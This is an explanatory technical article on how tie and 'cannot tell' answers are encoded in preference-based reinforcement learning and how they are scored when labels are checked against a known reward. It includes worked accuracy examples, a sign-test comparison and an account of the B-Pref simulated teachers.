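# Scoring ties, skips and "cannot tell" answers when preference labels are checked against a known reward

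## Preference queries and the four answers a labeler can give

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from comparisons between pieces of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be computed from a robot's sensor readings. A person who cannot write that function can often still watch two attempts and pick the better one, and preference-based methods infer a reward function from many such choices. Developers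 of language models use the same technique on pairs of texts.

Instead of choosing a clip, labelers may answer that both are equally good or that they cannot tell which is better. Researchers often check labels against a known reward function, and they must then decide how to count these answers. Their decision affects both the accuracy they report and the reward the agent learns from.

### The training loop

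Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximize the output of a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward for each step. The second cuts segments (clips of fixed length) from the agent's recorded behaviour and sends them to a labeler in pairs. Each pair is a query. The third adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far, and the first then continues with the updated model.

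*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, describes the same scheme as alternating between agent learning and reward learning. The scheme's outline has changed little since. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses data collected in advance and fits an advantage function, which rates actions relative to the alternatives, instead of a reward. It still learns from pairs of segments with a label for the preferred one.

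Labeling takes modest human effort. In the 2017 experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds and contractors needed three to five seconds per query. They answered 700 queries for a simulated robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours. Labelers must keep answering queries as the agent improves, however. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their queries at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. Labelers therefore see the agent at every stage, from random movement to near-competence, and many queries contain two clips that are about equally bad or equally good.

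### Four answers and their encoding

The interface of Christiano and colleagues offered four answers. Lee and colleagues write each label as two numbers, the weight on the first segment and the weight on the second:

- The first segment is better: (1, 0).
- The second segment is better: (0, 1).
- Both are equally good, a tie answer: (0.5, 0.5).
- The labeler cannot tell, a skip: no label, and the researchers discard the query.

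An answer is decisive if it picks one of the two segments. The two numbers in a label form a probability distribution over the segments, so they add up to 1, and a tie assigns 0.5 to each segment.

The written instructions for the 2017 contractors distinguished a tie from a skip. Contractors were to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand what was going on or found the clip hard to evaluate. For a task in which the agent balances a pendulum, the instructions warned of many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. If the pendulum has fallen in both clips, the labeler has seen everything that matters and has no reason to prefer either one. One clip may be much better than the other if the pendulum is out of view in both, but the labeler cannot tell.

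A labeler who answers "equal" judges the two segments to be equally good, and that judgement can be right or wrong. "Cannot tell" means only that the labeler couldn't compare them, which a wider camera angle or a longer clip might have made possible. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game Qbert were confusing in this way, and their Atari instructions asked contractors to answer "can't tell" only when they were really confused.

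Formal preference notation includes indifference but not abstention. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a set of relations from the economist David Kreps: strict preference in either direction, weak preference in either direction, and indifference, where no preferred option can be distinguished.

In practice, the line between a tie and "cannot tell" is less sharp than in the pendulum example. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) adds an "About Equal" option to the comparison and models it as a failure to perceive a difference. A model parameter controls this, and when it is zero, the simulated person always perceives which option is better. On that reading, a tie also carries information about the labeler, since the two segments may differ by an amount too small for a person to notice.

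### Interfaces that merge "equal" and "cannot tell"

Many interfaces have a single button for ties and skips. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers commonly let labelers avoid a hard choice in order to reduce noise, and this one option may cover incomparability, uncertainty and perceived similarity. One button is enough to keep forced guesses out of the data, but it doesn't record the labeler's reason, which is needed later to decide whether to store the answer as a tie or a skip.

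The survey describes "equally preferable" as the common interpretation. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a platform for collecting feedback from crowds, encodes comparisons as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). This format has no code for a skip, so an annotator who cannot decide and does not want to guess can only record a tie. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for robot learning, uses the same three labels but defines (0.5, 0.5) as "incomparable". Training then treats two clips that a labeler could not compare as equally good.

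Other systems merge the answers the opposite way, by treating ties as skips. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human labeler with a vision language model, which compares two images of the agent's progress. A label of −1 means that the images are "incomparable or equally preferable", and the system leaves every such pair out of reward model training. Yet the prompt tells the model to return −1 when it sees no discernible difference, which is closer to a tie than to a skip. The system therefore discards judgements of equality. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) follows this approach, with −1 meaning "no preference".

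A few studies discourage or remove the tie answer. The survey cites Verma and colleagues (2023), who did not allow ties because they considered such cases too rare to matter much. In the user study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose with the left and right arrow keys and could press the space bar for "equal", but were told to avoid it. A low rate of ties in such data is weak evidence of how often people saw no difference.

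### From answers to a reward model

To learn from the labels, researchers need a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly all the systems above use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the predicted return of a segment, that is, the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to its steps. The probability that a labeler prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ is then

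$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)]\right)}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in predicted return. The probability is one half when the two returns are equal, and it approaches 1 as the first segment's return grows relative to the second's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. They also assume that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95% however large the difference.

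Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels. For one query with the label $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ it is

$$\text{loss} = -\mu_1 \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - \mu_2 \log P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1].$$

Suppose the reward model predicts a return of 2 for the first segment and 1 for the second. The difference is 1, and the model gives the first segment a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Each of the four answers then has a different effect:

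| Answer | Label | Loss | Effect of training on the predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | (1, 0) | 0.31 | Widens it |
| Second is better | (0, 1) | 1.31 | Narrows it strongly, towards a reversal |
| Equal | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.81 | Narrows it towards zero |
| Cannot tell | none | none | None |

A tie answer trains the reward model to predict equal returns for the two segments, since its loss is lowest (about 0.69) when the predictions match. A skip does not change the model. An interface that stores "cannot tell" as (0.5, 0.5) therefore trains the model toward equal predictions for segments whose true returns may be far apart. Discarding "equal" answers removes a usable constraint.

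The table also shows what happens when labelers have to choose and guess at random. Half the guesses produce a loss of 0.31 and half a loss of 1.31, so the average is 0.81, the same as for a tie answer. Over many queries, forced guesses pull the predicted returns together just as ties would, but with more noise. The tie button is still useful, though. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also assumes that labelers without a tie option choose at random between equal items. It concludes that if people's real preferences follow an extended Bradley-Terry model, which gives ties their own probability, an ordinary reward model trained on the forced choices will differ significantly from the real one in the strength of preferences.

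### A known reward as the answer key

The method is meant for tasks without a reward function, but researchers mostly test it on tasks that have one. Christiano and colleagues hid the reward from the agent, trained it on comparisons alone, and used the hidden reward to measure how well it had done. Researchers can also check labels against this ground-truth reward, with the higher-return segment counting as better.

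When the reward is known, a program can take the labeler's place. Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with those of a "synthetic oracle" that always picks the segment with the higher return. On the simulated robot tasks, the human labels typically ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. Lee and colleagues call such a program a simulated teacher. They argue for using one because testing every candidate algorithm on people takes too long and nobody has access to a person's internal reward function. A simulated teacher answers at once, and the researcher can measure the trained agent against the reward that generated the answers.

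Human labelers can also be checked against the known reward. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) showed a crowd of labelers pairs of clips of a simulated walker and counted how often the crowd's label matched the one computed from the task's reward.

A label can disagree with the known reward even when the labeler has made no mistake. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. On the task with a four-legged "Ant" robot, human labels led to better results than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer an upright robot. *Residual Reward Models* describes comparisons in which most labelers preferred the segment with the lower return, since a segment with a high return can still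 look clumsy or indirect. Its interface displayed both returns above the clips, for reference in ambiguous cases. The labels are therefore a poor measure of how well people judge close pairs, because a labeler in doubt could simply choose the clip with the higher return.

A more basic mismatch between the key and the labelers is in how often they give ties. Returns in the robot tasks are real numbers, and two of them are almost never equal. The key therefore ranks one clip higher even when the reward gap, the absolute difference between the two returns, is far too small for anyone to see. In the first round of labeling by Metcalf and colleagues, the synthetic labeler produced no ties, while the crowd gave tie labels on all three tasks. Atari games are an exception because points are sparse and both clips often earn zero, in which case the oracle of Christiano and colleagues answered "equal".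 They remarked that such ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common.

Papers differ even on how to label two segments with exactly equal returns. Metcalf and colleagues define this case as a tie. The perfect teacher of Lee and colleagues prefers the first segment if its return is higher and the second "otherwise", so equal returns count as a win for the second. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), the oracle's label is 1 if the second segment has the higher return and 0 if not, so equal returns count as a win for the first. These conventions rarely matter when returns are continuous, so the oracles' designers needed to give ties little attention. Researchers who want more ties in the answer key have to add a tie band, a range of reward gaps they treat as too small to count, and choose its width.

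When the known reward favours one option, the score depends on how much credit a tie or a skip earns, and the difference can be large. In *DAPPER* (2025), people compared robot behaviours against a known target. On the most similar pairs, they called around 60% of the queries indistinguishable, and when they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time. If every "indistinguishable" counts as an error, their score on these pairs is only about a third. If each earns half a point, as a coin flip would on average, their score is between 60% and 70%.

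## Ways of counting ties and skips in an accuracy figure

A known reward shows whether a decisive answer is right, but the researcher still has to choose how to score ties and skips. The researcher can leave them out, count them as errors, give them half a point each, or accept a tie as correct when the two returns are close enough. The same answers can score 50% or 83% depending on the rule, and the ranking of two labelers can reverse.

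### Four formulas

Suppose a labeler sees $N$ queries and gives $C$ correct decisive answers, $W$ wrong decisive answers, $T$ ties and $S$ skips, so that $N = C + W + T + S$. Three of the rules need only these counts:

$$\text{answered-only} = \frac{C}{C+W}, \qquad \text{all-query} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{half-credit} = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}(T+S)}{N}.$$

Three-way accuracy also requires a tie band. Write $T_{\text{in}}$ for the ties on pairs inside the band and $C_{\text{out}}$ for the correct decisive answers on pairs outside it. Then

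$$\text{three-way} = \frac{C_{\text{out}} + T_{\text{in}}}{N - S}.$$

Inside the band, the key's answer is "equal", so choosing either segment counts as an error, even if the chosen segment has a slightly higher return.

The answered share, which some papers call the query clarity ratio, is $a = (C+W)/N$. If $p$ is the answered-only accuracy, all-query accuracy is $a \times p$ and half-credit accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + a(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Readers can therefore calculate both if a paper reports the answered share and the answered-only accuracy. Three-way accuracy also depends on which answers fall inside the band, so it can't be calculated from these two figures alone.

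Much of the recent evidence on ties comes from comparisons of language models, which often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. The answer key is usually a human vote or a verified solution instead of a reward, but the counting problem is the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) scored the same votes in two ways. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and an inconsistent verdict counted as a tie. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 66% of 1,343 votes when a tie was a third label, and on 85% of the 859 votes that remained without ties. Two random judges would agree 33% of the time under the first rule and 50% under the second, so part of the rise comes from an easier test.

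The vote counts matter more when judges tie at different rates. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, three judges look nearly equal under the no-tie rule. GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, GPT-4 scored 64%, GPT-3.5 54% and Claude 53%. The percentages without ties don't show that Claude settled far fewer pairs than GPT-4. Each judge started with about 3,060 votes, and the no-tie figures cover 1,944 of them for GPT-4 but only 1,475 for Claude.

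Two accuracy figures don't fully replace the share of items answered. *MindTailor* (2026), which evaluates a system for emotional support, reports "exact" agreement, which includes ties, and "directional" agreement, which covers only items where neither judge chose a tie. For three pairs of LLM judges, exact agreement ranges from 0.66 to 0.76 and directional agreement from 0.82 to 0.91. Readers can't work out from these figures how many items had a tie, because exact agreement also includes items that both judges called equal.

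All-query accuracy is easiest to defend when every pair has a real winner. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, each with one objectively correct answer and one incorrect answer. A judge sees each pair in both orders. The benchmark counts one correct verdict and one tie as correct, but counts two ties or two contradictory verdicts as an error, on the grounds that the judge is guessing or cannot tell the answers apart. Under this rule, a judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would be right both times on only a quarter of the pairs, so a score of 50% is well above that kind of guessing.

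### Two labelers under each rule

Suppose 30 of 100 queries lie in the tie band. Labeler A uses the tie and skip buttons freely, while labeler B always picks a segment.

| Labeler and queries | Right | Wrong | Tie | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 70 queries outside the band | 45 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| A, 30 queries inside the band | 5 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| B, 70 queries outside the band | 57 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
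| B, 30 queries inside the band | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

"Right" here means that the labeler picked the segment with the higher return, however small the reward gap. A has 60 decisive answers, 50 of them right, plus 25 ties and 15 skips. B has 100 decisive answers, 72 of them right. The scores are:

| Rule | Labeler A | Labeler B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered-only | 50/60 = 83.3% | 72/100 = 72% | A |
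| All-query | 50/100 = 50% | 72/100 = 72% | B |
| Half-credit | (50 + 20)/100 = 70% | 72/100 = 72% | B |
| Three-way | (45 + 20)/85 = 76.5% | 57/100 = 57% | A |
| *Answered share* | *60%* | *100%* | |

B scores 72% under the first three rules because B always chooses, leaving no ties or skips to count differently. A's score varies by 33 points. Someone who wants labels that are usually right when they exist would hire A, but B is the better choice if every query needs an answer. Labelers who know the rule may also change their behaviour, since answered-only accuracy rewards them for answering only the pairs they are surest about.

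Half-credit accuracy puts B only slightly ahead of A. It equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + (C - W)/2N$, so it ranks labelers on the same queries by right answers minus wrong ones, which is 50 − 10 = 40 for A and 72 − 28 = 44 for B. B leads because its 40 additional decisive answers were slightly better than guessing, with 22 right and 18 wrong.

Two real judges show the same reversal. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared human votes with two automatic methods. In one, GPT-4.1 read both answers and chose between them. In the other, a program scored each answer by the individual facts, or "nuggets", that it contained. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of the queries ties. Where people had picked a winner, it made the same choice 2,298 times and the opposite choice 1,102 times. The nugget method called more ties, and made the same choice 1,862 times and the opposite choice 817 times. The nugget method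 therefore scores higher on answered-only accuracy, with 69.5% against 67.6% for GPT-4.1. If both methods covered the same queries, as the direct comparison of counts implies, GPT-4.1 scores higher on all-query accuracy because it has more matches. It also scores higher on half-credit accuracy, because its matches exceed its opposite choices by 1,196, compared with 1,045 for the nugget method.

### The coin flip and the worst case

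Half a point may look like an arbitrary compromise, but it is the average result of a definite procedure. Suppose a program settles each of the $T + S$ unanswered queries by flipping a fair coin. As long as the key names a winner for every pair, each flip is right with probability one half, whichever segment is better. The expected number of correct answers is then

$$C + \tfrac{1}{2}(T + S),$$

and dividing by $N$ gives half-credit accuracy. For labeler A this is 50 + 20 = 70 out of 100. The result of actually flipping 40 coins would vary, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so most runs would put A between 64% and 76%. Half-credit accuracy gives the average without that noise.

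The calculation is exact if a coin decides the unanswered queries, but only a guess if a person does. If the researcher had removed both buttons and made A choose, A might have got anywhere from none to all of the 40 remaining queries right, for an accuracy between 50% and 90%. These worst-case bounds assume nothing about A. The lower bound is all-query accuracy, the midpoint is half-credit accuracy, and the distance between the bounds is the unanswered share, here 40 points. B's 72% lies inside the range, so we cannot tell from the data which labeler would do better under forced choice. A would overtake B by getting more than 22 of the 40 (55%) right.

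There is some evidence that judges would do better than a coin flip. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers one at a time from 0 to 100. The scores took only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same question received identical scores 67% of the time. The researchers then showed GPT-5 both answers together. On 3,662 pairs that had tied although the answer key preferred one answer, GPT-5 made a choice 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. If A did equally well on the 40 open queries, its overall accuracy would be about 81%, well above B's.

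That figure is probably too high for labelers like A. GPT-5 gave ties because it used a coarse scale and never saw the two answers side by side, whereas A compared the segments directly and saw no reason to prefer either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) provides a closer parallel. It examined how probable each possible verdict was for a judge model. GPT-4o's most probable verdict was a tie in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the setup. In those cases, the average over the whole distribution still favored the right answer 61% to 73% of the time, so the model's ties concealed a weak preference that was usually correct. The simplest way to test whether a human labeler's ties do the same is to show some of the tied queries again without a tie button.

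### Why dropping unanswered queries raises the score

Answered-only accuracy counts only the queries a labeler chose to answer. If these are easier than the rest, the score is higher than the labeler would get on the full set.

A labeler who is right on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard pairs would score 75% on a test with 50 of each if forced to answer everything. If the labeler instead answers all the easy pairs but skips 40 of the hard ones, the expected result is 45 right answers out of 50 easy pairs and 6 out of 10 hard pairs, or 51 out of 60. Answered-only accuracy is then 85%. The ten-point gain comes entirely from the skips, because the labeler's judgement is the same in both cases.

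In general, let $s$ be the probability that the labeler answers a given query and $c$ the probability of being right if forced to answer it. If the decision to answer carries no further information about being right, then

$$\text{answered-only} - \text{forced-choice} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, c)}{\bar{s}},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s$, the expected answered share. The covariance measures whether labelers answer more often on the pairs they would get right. When skips fall at random, it is zero and dropping them does no harm. When hard pairs attract the skips, it is positive, and a low answered share magnifies the effect.

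Published data support both halves of this condition. Closer pairs are harder to judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5's accuracy on the formerly tied pairs rose steadily from 66.3% where the gap in the key was small to 94.1% where it was large. Closer pairs also produce more ties. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) counted ties in Chatbot Arena for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for nearly level pairs, in which the winner took no more than 60% of decisive votes.

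Lee also recalculated the results with different rules for ties, comparing the margin, which is the distance between a model's share of votes and one half. At the 10th percentile, the margin was 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 with each tie split into two half-votes, and 0.093 with every tie counted against one model. Detecting a difference took roughly twice as many votes under the last rule as under the first. Lee still drops ties in the main analysis and describes this as a best case, since a decisive vote carries the most information about direction. Accuracy calculated only on answered comparisons is also a best case.

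A fairer comparison of A and B would score both on the 60 queries that A answered. If B also got 50 of those right, it would be as accurate as A on them and would have answered 40 more queries. The counts above don't show how many of the 60 B got right, so a researcher would need to keep the individual answers to make this comparison. The no-tie figures for LLM judges have the same weakness, because each judge's percentage covers a different subset of the votes.

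Labelers may also skip pairs with a large reward gap, for example because the pendulum is off the screen. They would still be guessing if forced to answer, so dropping these queries also raises the score, but the errors from those guesses would be due more to the camera view than to the labeler.

### How the width of the tie band moves the score

Three-way accuracy avoids treating a sensible "equal" as a failure, but the score depends on the width of the band. Widening the band moves queries into it one at a time, and the effect of each move depends on the labeler's answer:

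- A tie answer changes from wrong to right.
- A correct decisive answer changes from right to wrong.
- A wrong decisive answer stays wrong.
- A skip stays out of the calculation.

Widening the band therefore raises a labeler's score as long as the newly included queries contain more ties than correct choices. With no band, all 25 of A's ties count as errors, and A scores 50/85, or 58.8%, against 72% for B. With a band of 30 queries, 20 of A's ties become correct and 5 of its correct choices become errors, which raises its score to 76.5%. B's score drops to 57% because 15 of its correct choices become errors. If the band covered all 100 queries, A would score 25/85, or 29.4%, and B would score 0%. The ranking reverses somewhere between no band and a band of 30 queries, although neither labeler's answers change.

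A labeler who answers "equal" every time scores the share of queries inside the band, which is 30% here. A researcher could push that score to any level by widening the band, so a three-way figure means little unless the band and its share of queries are reported with it. Many researchers set the width by hand, though work on machine translation has found ways to choose it from the data.

The rule also penalizes labelers who have no tie button. If B's interface offered only two choices, B could not have scored above 70%, because either choice would count as wrong on all 30 queries inside the band. To compare forced choices with free ones, a researcher can score only the 70 queries outside the band. B is right on 57 of them, or 81.4%. A is right on 45 of the 52 that A answered decisively, or 86.5%, but that figure again excludes 18 queries on which A made no choice.

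Agreement figures can depend on how often judges declare ties, even after correcting for chance. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, allows the labels A, B and tie. It compared eight LLM judges with one another using raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Large differences in how often the judges declared ties changed both measures.

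### The dropping rule in OpenAI's summarization study

An influential use of answered-only scoring appears in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), for which researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers compared two summaries on a nine-point scale of how confident they were that one was better than the other. To check the labelers, the researchers made some of the same comparisons themselves and calculated how often they and the labelers preferred the same summary. They ignored the confidence level and excluded every comparison in which the labeler or the researcher was indifferent, so a random labeler would score 50%.

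Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easiest ones. The hardest comparisons were between two varied samples from a single trained model, and the easiest were between a sample from a weaker model and a summary written by a person. Agreement over the training data averaged 73%, plus or minus 3 points.

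This study checked labels against a researcher's opinion, which can differ between researchers, whereas a known reward gives the same answer every time. On one subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time (±4 points). Labeler error therefore cannot explain all of the 23% of cases where labelers and researchers disagreed. Discussion raised the researchers' agreement with each other to about 95%, which suggests that many of their disagreements came from haste or from different readings of the task.

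Excluding a comparison when either side is indifferent removes pairs that are likely to be close, so these percentages probably overstate agreement on the full set. The size of the effect depends on how many comparisons were excluded, a number missing from the study's account of its quality checks. For example, if one comparison in five was excluded, 77% agreement would fall to 72% with half credit for each exclusion, and to 62% with every exclusion counted as a disagreement.

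In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues avoided exclusions by making labelers pick the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, and with the hired labelers 46% of the time on Reddit summaries. They noted that such queries have no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the texts are similar. These percentages are much lower than those of 2020 but not directly comparable, because the labelers had four options instead of two and nobody removed the close cases.

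When training a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues kept the labels that labelers were unsure about. They set a confidence threshold for each labeler, above which they expected 80% agreement with the researchers. Labels below the threshold improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but they were "still better to include than to omit". Leaving out the labelers with the poorest agreement did not help either. However, the researchers used only confident labels in the validation set, which helped them choose between reward models. A hesitant choice can thus be too noisy for a test but still useful for training, where many weak signals add up. These labels all named a preferred summary, so the result does not show how to treat ties.

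### Ties in the sign test

Statisticians have argued for decades about the same counting problem in the sign test, which goes back to John Arbuthnot's 1710 study of births. The test takes pairs of measurements, such as each patient's heart rate before and after a drug, and counts the positive and negative differences. If the drug has no effect, the two should be about equally common. A difference of exactly zero has no sign, so the statistician has to decide how to handle it.

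Hemelrijk (1952), in *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present*, compared two conflicting recommendations. Dixon and Mood (1946) counted half the ties as positive and half as negative, while a 1951 textbook by Dixon and Massey left them out. Hemelrijk proved that leaving ties out gives the more powerful test, meaning that it detects a real difference more often, and that the advantage grows with the share of ties. A third option is to give each tie a random sign. Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010), in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties*, report that Putter and Hemelrijk both proved this is never the better choice.

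Labeler A's answers show why. A test of whether A does better than chance can treat right answers as positive, wrong answers as negative and the 40 unanswered queries as zeros. If the zeros are dropped, A has 50 right answers where guessing would give an average of 30, with a standard deviation of 3.9. If they are split, A has 70 where guessing would give an average of 50. The excess is 20 in both cases, but the split version compares it with a standard deviation of 5, which treats the 40 half-points as if they were random guesses. The probability of doing this well by guessing is about 1 in 12 million if the zeros are dropped and 1 in 25,000 if they are split. Giving the zeros random signs would leave the average excess at 20 but add the noise of 40 coin flips to A's total.

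In later work, Bian and colleagues keep the zeros instead of dropping them. Their "trinomial" test subtracts the number of negative differences from the number of positive ones and compares the result with the spread expected for the observed share of zeros. In simulated samples of ten pairs, half of them ties on average, the trinomial test detected a real effect 53% of the time, compared with 35% for the sign test. Part of this gain arises because the sign test is too conservative in small samples. When there was no effect, it gave a false alarm in 1.3% of these samples, although its nominal limit was 5%, and the trinomial test did so in 3.3%.

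Bian and colleagues also report the statistician Knut Wittkowski's suggestion to consider where the ties come from. If rounding produced them, the underlying values differ and the analysis might include them. If the values are equal, the ties give no information about direction. Preference labels contain both kinds of tie. Two robot clips can differ in return by too little for a person to see, which has the same effect as rounding, and two Atari clips can both score zero.

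Most textbooks and software still delete zero differences. A statistics course page from the University of Minnesota calls this the "zero fudge" and criticizes it with an extreme example. In the example, 21 of 25 differences are positive, and the p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there were no effect, is 0.00046. Adding a million zeros to the data does not change the p-value, even though the treatment now makes no difference in almost every case. The page describes a conservative alternative that counts the zeros as evidence for no effect.

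*On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests* (Dey, Manjourides and Randles, 2019) attributes the dispute over zeros to a confusion of two questions. Zeros are irrelevant to whether increases or decreases are more common, so a researcher asking that should discard them. A researcher asking what the typical response is should keep them, because it may be "no change". The paper's heart-rate example has 15 increases and 3 decreases. The usual sign test gives a p-value of 0.0075 for any number of zeros, while the paper's test of the typical response gives 0.022 with two zeros, 0.067 with four and 0.57 with twelve.

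The same division applies to answered-only and all-query accuracy. Answered-only accuracy is for judging whether A's choices are more often right than wrong, and the evidence that they are is very strong. All-query accuracy is for judging whether A gives the right answer to a typical query. A was right on 50 of the 100 queries, and someone who flipped a coin for every query would get at least 50 right 54% of the time.

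## The B-Pref simulated teachers

The accuracy formulas score answers that a labeler has already given. With a simulated teacher, researchers can also decide in advance which pairs the teacher will tie or skip, and then see how well an agent learns from the resulting labels. Lee and colleagues built the B-Pref benchmark for such experiments. Earlier studies had used a perfect teacher, which always picks the segment with the higher return. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and wrote a teacher with five faults that researchers can switch on separately: noisy choices, accidental mistakes, short-sightedness, skips and ties.

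### How the teacher answers a query

For each query, the teacher adds up the ground-truth rewards in both segments and then takes these steps in order:

1. If the better segment's return is below the skip threshold, the teacher gives no label.
2. Otherwise, if the reward gap is below the equal threshold, it answers (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise, it picks one of the two segments, with possible noise and mistakes.

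The pick in step 3 is a random draw from a Bradley-Terry model with two extra settings. The teacher picks the first segment with probability

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[R_\gamma(\sigma^1) - R_\gamma(\sigma^2)]\right)}, \qquad R_\gamma(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a segment and $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$. The rationality constant $\beta$ controls the noise. At zero, the teacher picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it picks the higher return more and more reliably. With $\beta = 1$, the better segment wins 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 99% of the time if the gap is 5. The discount factor $\gamma$ imitates a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. At 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the total weight. After the draw, the teacher reverses its answer with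 probability $\epsilon$.

Lee and colleagues tested six versions, each with at most one fault:

| Teacher | Changed setting | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (perfect) | None | Picks the higher return |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | Often picks the wrong segment when the gap is small |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Favours the segment with the better ending |
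| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Gives no label when both returns are low |
| Equal | Equal threshold above 0 | Ties when the returns are close |

A list in the paper's appendix gives the Mistake teacher an error rate of 0, which would make it identical to the perfect teacher. This is presumably a misprint, since the main text and the documentation that Lee and colleagues published with their code both give 0.1.

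The perfect teacher never declares a tie, even on identical returns, because its equal threshold is zero and no gap is smaller than zero. When returns are equal, its formula picks the second segment, but the general algorithm would flip a coin, because the probability above is then one half however large $\beta$ is. Either way, the label doesn't reflect the quality of the segments. In a game where many segments earn exactly zero, such pairs would add many random labels to the data.

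The skip and tie tests use the full returns, while the final pick uses the discounted ones. A short-sighted teacher that can also declare ties would therefore compare whole clips to decide whether they are close, but then pick a winner mainly by how the clips end.

### A threshold that follows the agent

Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so a fixed threshold of, say, 3 points might cover nearly every pair in one task and none in another. Lee and colleagues avoid this by linking the threshold to the agent's current performance:

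$$\delta = \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1.$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode (one full attempt at the task), and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the average return per episode under the agent's current policy. The product of the first two factors is the return of an average segment, and the threshold is a tenth of that. The Skip and Equal teachers both use this rule.

Take segments of 50 steps and episodes of 1,000. If the agent averages 600 per episode, an average segment earns 30 and the threshold is 3. Earlier in training, when the agent averaged only 100, an average segment earned 5 and the threshold was 0.5. The following table shows how a teacher with both tests switched on, and no other faults, would answer the same pairs at these two points:

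| Returns of the two segments | Average return 100 (threshold 0.5) | Average return 600 (threshold 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.1 | Skip | Skip |
| 2.5 and 0.5 | First is better | Skip |
| 4 and 2 | First is better | Tie |
| 31 and 29 | First is better | Tie |
| 34 and 29 | First is better | First is better |

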